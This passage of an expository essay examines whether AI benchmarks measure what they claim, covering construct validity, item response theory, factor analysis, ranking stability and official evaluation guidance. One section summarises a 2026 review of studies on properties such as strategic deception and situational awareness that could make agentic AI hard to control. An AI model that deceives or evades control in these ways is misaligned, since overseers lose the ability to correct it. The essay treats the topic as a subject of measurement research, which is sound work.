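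He still recommends starting from a theory of human abilities, because readers interpret words like "reasoning" as if they described a person. That is a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds for models, but not to assume that it does. If it doesn't hold, researchers can revise the network for models, but must then warn readers that the word now means something different. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend borrowing social scientists' methods for designing and checking measurements, but warn against simply giving models the competency tests that people take.

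### "General" ability

Many benchmarks are presented as measures of something even broader than reasoning. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent general ability in vision or language. They examine two influential examples, ImageNet and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a collection of English tasks.

ImageNet's designers took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words other researchers built for a different purpose. One analysis found that 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's designers informally surveyed colleagues and collected 30 proposals, then narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and whether existing systems left room for improvement. The resulting tasks do not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling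 negation. They also mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no clear limit. Microsoft nonetheless described beating the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

A random sample of 1,000 items can represent millions of others if a designer can say which items belong to the whole collection. The conclusion of Raji and colleagues therefore does not follow from the finite size of a benchmark alone. "Language understanding" has no such list to sample from, so designers choose the tasks instead.

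A defender of general benchmarks could reply that intelligence tests are finite too, and that if performance on many different tasks depends on a common factor, a small selection could predict the rest. This would be a good argument for a benchmark whose predictions held on tasks its designers had not chosen, but containing many tasks is not enough to make a benchmark general.

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, building sets of items that each probe a particular skill, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

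### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that links the term to things people can observe. The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures that apply the definition, and the measurements are the results. Their main example is measuring how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The table adds a simple mathematics benchmark for comparison.

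| Level | Demeaning text | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every way in which text might demean any group | Everything people mean by mathematical reasoning |
| Systematized concept | The number of times certain patterns occur, such as comparing chosen groups to animals | The share of a defined class of problems that a system answers correctly with sound steps |
| Measurement instruments | Annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up the counts | Problems, gold answers and a grader that checks the steps |
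| Measurements | The total for a set of outputs | The system's score |

The levels separate disagreements about definitions from faults in the instruments. People with disabilities might object that the definition of demeaning text omits calling them "inspirational". Better annotators would not fix this, because they would still be applying the wrong definition. A programming error that left one pattern out of the total, however, could be fixed without changing the definition. Shortcuts divide in a similar way. The word "nobody" gave away answers in SNLI because of how workers wrote the items, which is a fault in the instrument. The argument over whether "amazing" is a fair clue in film reviews is about the definition of understanding.

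Wallach and colleagues find that benchmark designers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, without explicitly defining the concept. The designers of the MATH benchmark described mathematical reasoning as problem-solving, while those of FrontierMath were interested in contributions to mathematical research. A system could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong. Explicit definitions would make the difference clear, and people who cannot assess a grading program could still dispute the definitions.

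The framework leaves open which of the three accounts of validity is correct. Wallach and colleagues require the definition to explain how the concept either causes the observable phenomena or consists of them. A designer can therefore treat reasoning as a hidden cause of correct answers or as a pattern of performance, but must say which.

### Whether these standards are too strict

Few benchmarks would be published if designers had to meet all of these standards first. In a review reported by *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half of the benchmarks would fail for lack of an agreed definition alone. On a strict reading of the causal account, perhaps no current reasoning benchmark has been shown to be valid for language models. But developers still need to compare systems, and an imperfect test may be better than none.

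Wallach and colleagues answer the related objection that existing evaluations "kind of work". They argue that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. They accept that changing established practice will take a lot of work. Their argument justifies that effort, but they don't say what a developer should do with a flawed benchmark in the meantime.

A developer can often keep the benchmark and make a narrower claim. Brand and Denain, for example, read a high score on SWE-bench Verified as evidence of skill at small repairs, not at software engineering in general. Cronbach and Meehl likewise let researchers use an unproven test for suggestions to check against other evidence, but not for final decisions about people.

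This reply works less well when the narrow claim is of little use. A hospital wants to know whether a system can interpret its patients' scans, not whether it can answer a set of published questions about other scans. Wallach and colleagues ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, but they do not set a fixed threshold for how much is enough. In every case, they ask for a clear account of the definition, the instruments and the checks.

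## What evidence designers use to decide that a benchmark is valid

No single result can show that a benchmark measures the capability it claims to, so designers combine several kinds of evidence. Each kind is useful only if some possible result would count against the benchmark.

| Evidence | What designers do | What would count against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the items with a definition of the construct | Important parts of the construct have few items or none |
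| Agreement and independence | Compare scores with those on other benchmarks | Scores disagree with tests of the same construct, or agree just as closely with tests of different ones |
| Internal structure | Check how systems' answers to different items relate | Stronger systems do worse on some items, or the items fall into unrelated groups |
| Prediction | Compare scores with success in actual use | Systems with higher scores do no better |
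| Errors | Sort wrong answers by cause | Many errors come from something else, such as the answer format |
| Human baselines | Give the items to people | Competent people fail, or people without the skill succeed |

Tests that withhold or edit parts of an item add evidence about how systems reach correct answers. Consistent scores are not enough to show that a benchmark is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the capability it claims to measure.

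### Coverage

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchBrowser* that a benchmark's description often doesn't reveal what its items test. They built a tool that takes a user's description of a task and searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for ones that test it. A language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant when the task was writing a function in Python, but only 10% when it was writing one in the programming language Go. A high score for "programming" on these suites is therefore mostly evidence about a few popular languages. People who checked the tool's results often disagreed about how relevant an item was, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

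Gaps in coverage can be less obvious than a missing programming language. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

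Two tests of the same construct should rank systems similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with tests of other constructs, which is called discriminant validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, the correlations are not evidence that MATH measures mathematical skill in particular.

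To validate a new benchmark, designers usually have to compare it with older ones that may be invalid themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing groups of benchmarks drawn from a set of 56. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, model rankings agreed as closely between groups as within them. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly with others meant to measure the same thing.

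Both results are evidence against the benchmarks' labels but have several possible explanations. Reasoning and knowledge may be separate abilities that improve together as models grow. A word like "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

Diddee and colleagues found that reading the items can help explain why two tests rank models differently. The models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank almost last on HellaSwag items about the same religion. The first test includes a question about which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The HellaSwag items ask for the likeliest continuation of a text, such as a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism. Because the two sets require different things despite sharing a topic, the conflicting rankings do not show which set is faulty.

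### Item response theory

To study a benchmark's internal structure, researchers often use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each item from the same record of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If b = 0 and a = 1, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance and one with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. If a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the item reveals much more about which system is stronger.

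A longer version adds a lower limit c, since weak systems can guess, and an upper limit d, since even the strongest may not always give the gold answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used d to look for wrong gold answers. Stronger systems should match the gold answer more often on a sound item and less often on an item whose gold answer is wrong. For example, if c = 0.9, d = 0, a = 2 and b = 0, a system with an ability of −1 matches the gold answer 79% of the time, and one with an ability of 1 matches it 11% of the time. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better.

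Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong gold answers according to GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models. This check is not fully independent, because an error that strong models share would affect both the check and the method. Land and Bikel also read flagged items and found clear faults, including GSM8K mistakes that later benchmarks had copied unchanged. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the gold answer, was right on 91.5% of its top 200, so designers can get most of the benefit without fitting curves.

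Wrong gold answers can also help expose shortcuts, because being more capable should not help a system match them. Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate answers by how much people would prefer them, agreed with 78% of the detected errors, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to those benchmarks, but the answers alone cannot show which.

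### What a shared factor measures

Item response theory can also estimate several abilities at once. With two abilities, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b replaces a(θ − b) in the usual formula, so an item can depend mostly on one ability or on both. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, applies this approach to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about what each benchmark was for, the analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

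Most of the benchmarks matched their labels, but two did not:

- **BBQ** tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety tests. Its scores followed general reasoning much more closely. In one question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, the model has to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning instead of prejudice.
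- **WMDP** tests for dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and treats failure to provide it as the desired result. Models that reasoned better had lower scores, so a model could look safe here because it is ignorant.

People named the dimensions that the program found. A factor is whatever a set of scores has in common, and statistics alone cannot identify what that is. The "safety" factor, for example, might largely be a tendency to refuse suspicious requests. Reasoning and safety were also the dimensions most likely to appear, because six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and the other ten came from a safety suite.

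Kearns examined a factor that may mostly reflect the size of the models. The basic method, factor analysis, assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a system's list of scores, f its level on each hidden factor, L how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e the part of the scores that the factors do not explain. Kearns applied it to 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In people, psychologists might call such a factor general intelligence. In these models, its level rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Kearns regards the factor as a stand-in for size, although size explained only about 47% of its variation.

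Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes the factors depend on size and assumes a curved relationship between capability and score. Under this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same three factors, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. All three factors were still related to size. When Kearns used them to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, the average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. It is therefore still unclear whether these factors are real capabilities.

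Freiesleben suggests that researchers start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but that pattern of abilities did not hold for the models and tests in an earlier study that Kearns describes. In that 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac could not acceptably fit the theory's separate abilities to the scores of 591 language models. They settled on a general factor that affected every test, plus one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

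### Success outside the benchmark

A benchmark can have a tidy internal structure and still fail to predict anything useful. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that tests of structure and tests of prediction gave conflicting results about economic benchmarks for leading AI models. For a company using a benchmark to choose a system, evidence of prediction matters most.

An average score may also leave out information a user needs. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. If one always fails the same 30%, its owner can give those tasks to someone else, but if the other fails different tasks each time, its owner can never rely on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers ran every task five times because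 a single run can't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time.

### Errors and human baselines

If a benchmark measures the capability it claims to, most wrong answers should come from lacking that capability. On COGS, for instance, systems lost points partly because of how they had to number the words in a sentence, which has little to do with combining meanings. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which models rarely produced their best answers, which showed that they could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

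Studying errors is much less useful for finding shortcuts, because a successful shortcut gives the right answer. Designers also have to examine right answers. Beger and colleagues did this by asking models to state the rule behind each solution to a ConceptARC puzzle.

Human baselines can expose bad items, such as those in HellaSwag whose wrong endings were realistic enough to mislead people. They also provide a comparison for a system's score, if the right people take the test. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, gives the example of comparing an AI diagnostic tool with expert physicians, and says that many evaluations have no such baseline. But good human scores do not show that a system solves the task the way people do. For example, people agreed on SNLI's labels even though the dataset contained a shortcut that systems could use.

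### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often designers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

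One expert assessed each paper, and a second also assessed a random sample of 46. The average κ for their agreement was 0.524. For a question with k possible answers, this version of κ is

κ = (share of agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that the two experts agreed about 76% of the time. The figures below are therefore approximate, especially where they depend on a judgement, such as whether a definition is contested.

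| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Some benchmarks did not define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had no widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever dataset was easily available.

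The 53.4% figure is a high estimate because it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design reflected users' needs better. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and anything after 2024. Practice may have improved since then.

### Eight recommendations applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems.

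| Recommendation | What GSM8K's designers did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described school problems that use basic arithmetic and test informal reasoning | Separate the effects of reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less | Accept an expression such as "12 × 7" and let the grader calculate it |
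| Use representative items | Gave the writers varied starting examples and had people check the problems | Reword questions to test whether the phrasing matters |
| Acknowledge reused data | Wrote every problem from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No safeguards | Keep some items secret, and add a unique marker text that makes copies easy to find in training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Used a large sample and reported variation over several runs | Nothing |
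| Analyse errors | No analysis | Sort the errors by type, as later researchers did |
| Justify construct validity | Explained how the dataset differed from earlier ones in quality and size | Explain how the problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" for measuring performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They find the scores less convincing as evidence of logical reasoning.

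Designers can follow the checklist and still miss faults. GSM8K's designers had people check the problems, but Land and Bikel found mistakes that had spread to other benchmarks.

### Starting from the claim

A framework that Salaudeen and colleagues published in 2025 begins with the claim that someone wants to base on a score, and then asks what evidence that claim requires. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, used it to judge 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception. They considered three questions:

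- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the intended property, or something else, such as memorised text?
- **Content validity:** does it cover the whole property?
- **External validity:** do the results apply outside the experiment?

Three of the researchers answered each question independently and settled differences by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any question, they classed its evidence as speculative. No study had high external validity, and none received their highest rating as evidence for a dangerous property. They add that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking irresponsible risks.

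The framework makes such judgements easier to inspect, but people can still disagree about them. The overall verdict for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

### What official guidance requires

Kearns notes that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under stricter rules, which gives governments a practical interest in valid benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports that the accompanying code of practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.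 Internal validity here means that the result reflects what the evaluators were testing and not a flaw in their procedure.

The network, whose members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, tells evaluators to decide why they are testing a system, define the construct, and then consider whether the test measures it. Much of its advice repeats Bean and colleagues' checklist. It also tells evaluators to read some of the items themselves and to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. If a program does the grading, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. The network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score instead of what they wanted to know.

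In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the standards agency wants evaluators to state what they are measuring and how they will use the result. It also wants them to say whether a benchmark is only a proxy, report the uncertainty of its scores, and avoid claims beyond its scope. A second draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments.

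None of this settles how much evidence is enough. The open research questions that Keller and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation list include how to develop construct validity and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

### A decision that designers can defend

Designers can list the possible explanations for a high score, test the most likely alternatives to the one they favor, and limit their claim to what the results support. They can't show that only one explanation is possible. For GSM8K, a defensible claim would be that a system with a high score can solve most school math word problems like those in the dataset.

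Memorisation is one rival explanation for high scores. Researchers tested for it with GSM1k and found little sign of it in the leading models of 2024, though some other models showed more. Another explanation is that systems combine whatever numbers appear in a problem, as some models did on GSM-Symbolic. Any claim about a system's ability should therefore exclude problems with distracting information unless the system has passed a test that includes them.

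Both tests stayed close to the style or wording of the original problems, so models could still have relied on any phrases that give away which calculation to use. The results apply only to the models tested, so a claim about a newer system needs new evidence. A claim about logical reasoning in general would also need evidence from other kinds of problem.

Such a full defence is uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that 46.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with no evidence of validity, and that nearly every paper was weak in at least one area. At most 16% had both a case for validity and an estimate of statistical uncertainty. The review did not count how many designers list rival explanations.

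## Whether reliable rankings are enough

Few designers defend their benchmarks so fully, yet AI systems have improved enormously while researchers competed on them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt offers an explanation in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the standard criticisms, including that models exploit artifacts and that scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. But he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores. On this view, a benchmark works if the model it ranks first really is the best, even if nobody can say what capability a score of 85% measures.

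### ImageNet made again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions. With 10,000 new pictures, chance should rarely change a model's accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

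| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

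A model that originally scored 80% would now score about 68.6%, and one that scored 70% would score 57.5%, so a lead of 10 points grows to 11.1.

Researchers had tuned their models on the original test pictures for almost a decade. Later models still lost slightly less accuracy on new pictures than earlier ones did, though they should have lost the most if they had improved only by fitting the originals. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy almost returned to its original level. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, add that choosing pictures by looking at them, as ImageNet's makers did, favours stereotypical examples.

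The stable order is good evidence that the models had not just adapted to one set of pictures. It is weaker evidence that they avoided shortcuts, because pictures collected in the same way probably contain the same regularities. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them could do so in both test sets.

### A dataset built to be different

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, like the version of ImageNet used in competitions, but shares no classes with it. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned web pictures. A language model chose the pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell which dataset a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

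Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt. To rank the designs on ImageNet, they used publicly available networks that other developers had trained. Because they knew the ImageNet ranking, they might have kept adjusting a design until it ranked where they expected on ImageNot, so they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance.

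The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 times. AlexNet scored 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while the best design, EfficientNet V2, scored 85% and about 60%. EfficientNet V2 was therefore about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across all nine designs, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

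This result concerns designs, not trained models. A network trained on ImageNet could not be tested on ImageNot, because it has never learned the classes. The sample may also overstate how stable rankings are, since Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs partly for their popularity, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular. They warn against extending their conclusion to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities.

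### Why a shortcut may leave the order unchanged

Suppose that models A, B and C can solve 80%, 70% and 60% of a benchmark's items by using the intended capability. The items also contain a cue that gives away some answers. The table shows their scores in three cases:

| Model | Without the cue | Cue adds 10 points for every model | Every model uses the cue on the same half of the items | Models use the cue to different degrees |
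|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% |

When the cue adds 10 points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the ranking is right. The ranking is also right when every model uses the cue on half of the items, although C gains 20 points and A only 10. In the last column, C gains 25 points and A gains 2, which puts C, the weakest model, first.

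In general, if a stronger model has ability a₁ and gains g₁ from the cue, and a weaker one has ability a₂ and gains g₂, the order is right as long as

g₂ − g₁ < a₁ − a₂.

A shortcut therefore distorts a ranking most when models are close in ability but differ in how much they use the shortcut. Repeating the test may not reveal the problem. If a new benchmark contains the same cue, C will come first again, and the ranking will be reliable but wrong.

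The ImageNet comparisons may have avoided this because each design learned from the same pictures and had the same chance to pick up their cues. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so the cues their models can learn differ.

### Models that have practised the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied models that had practised a benchmark's type of task to different degrees. Such practice differs from contamination, because a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the benchmark. They consider this training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

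They tested 56 models on MMLU's academic questions and GSM8K's mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here C is the amount of computation used to train a model, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, c is the point at which accuracy starts to exceed r, and α is how quickly it then improves. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

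They propose correcting for this by training every model on the same practice questions before the test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage then became small and statistically insignificant. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

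A further experiment suggests that memorised items were not the main cause. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually count the option to which a model assigns the highest probability, as a continuation of the text, as its answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large advantage on the same questions when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to pick one. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

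Whether to use the corrected ranking depends on what the user wants to know. MMLU is meant to measure academic knowledge, so it makes sense to remove the effect of skill at multiple-choice questions from its scores. But practice with mathematics problems may be how a model learned to solve them. Someone who needs such problems solved today should prefer the model that has already practised, and the correction hides its advantage. The method also requires suitable training data and permission to train the model, which some commercial providers do not readily give.

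### Rankings that change with the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two rankings agree by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time. After each model had trained on each benchmark's own training data, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% agreement. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

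This supports Hardt's view that unequal practice causes much of the disagreement. However, the corrected rankings seem to reflect general strength more than the particular capability each benchmark is named after. Benchmarks of language understanding agreed as closely with benchmarks of question answering (0.76) as with one another (0.75). A single factor, which increased with the computation used in training, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

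Rankings of agents also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings on 22 agent benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. For models, they use the formula

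reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk)),

where n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E everything else. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not affect the result, just as the cue worth 10 points to everyone did not change the order.

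More tasks cannot compensate for too few scaffolds. If M and S are both 1 and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67. The estimates are rough, because the nine benchmarks that supplied most of the data had results from only two or three scaffolds each. But the set-up can also affect how leading models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 swap places on ARC-AGI-3 when it changes.

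Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a further difficulty, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models, A and B, by their average place on three tasks. A beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two new models lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average place becomes 2. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

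Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept that ImageNet's rankings survived years of reuse, but doubt that the same holds for generative models. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model, and relying on competitions with new tasks. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, but their concern is still reasonable, because leaked answers help only the models that have learned them, which can change the ranking.

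### What ImageNet results support

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as support for a particular interpretation of scores. They divide the claim that ImageNet measures progress in image classification into three inferences:

| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Results hold for new pictures of the same kind | Good, although researchers reused the test for years |
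| Extrapolation | Results hold on other image-classification benchmarks | Poor for accuracy, which often drops sharply, but good for rankings |
| Conceptualization | Results on benchmarks reflect image classification as a task | Plausible within limits set by the labels and the metric |

The limits in the last row are considerable. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. Its competition allowed five guesses per picture and marked the answer right if one of them matched the label. A system that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would be marked right. A system that made five sensible guesses about a picture of a dog in a street could be marked wrong because none matched the label. When experts listed every suitable label, the differences between models became smaller,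 so even scores that rank models correctly may exaggerate how much better one model is than another.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's rankings are good enough to track engineering progress in computer vision. They advise caution in using a model's ImageNet score to infer its accuracy on image classification in general.

### Decisions that need more than an order

A developer choosing between two image models would have lost little by trusting the original ImageNet ranking, but anyone who used the original error rates to plan for mistakes would have badly underestimated them. PNASNet Large stayed in the top three on the new pictures, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%.

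Deployment decisions often depend on absolute scores. If the best of three systems for reading scans misses a fifth of tumours, a hospital may have to reject all three. A developer that must not release a model able to help someone build a weapon needs to know whether its model can do so, not whether a competitor's would help more. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they are is still useful for judging whether they are ready to deploy. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a rule for turning scores into decisions should reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, treat different groups fairly and avoid wider harm.

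Shortcuts are especially likely to distort comparisons between people and models, because the two can use different cues. This weakens one defense of rankings, which is that they can include a known standard. A hospital satisfied with its radiologists, for example, may only need to know that a system ranks above them. But on the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, a text-only model ranked above radiologists, so a hospital that relied on that ranking would have chosen a system that cannot read X-rays.
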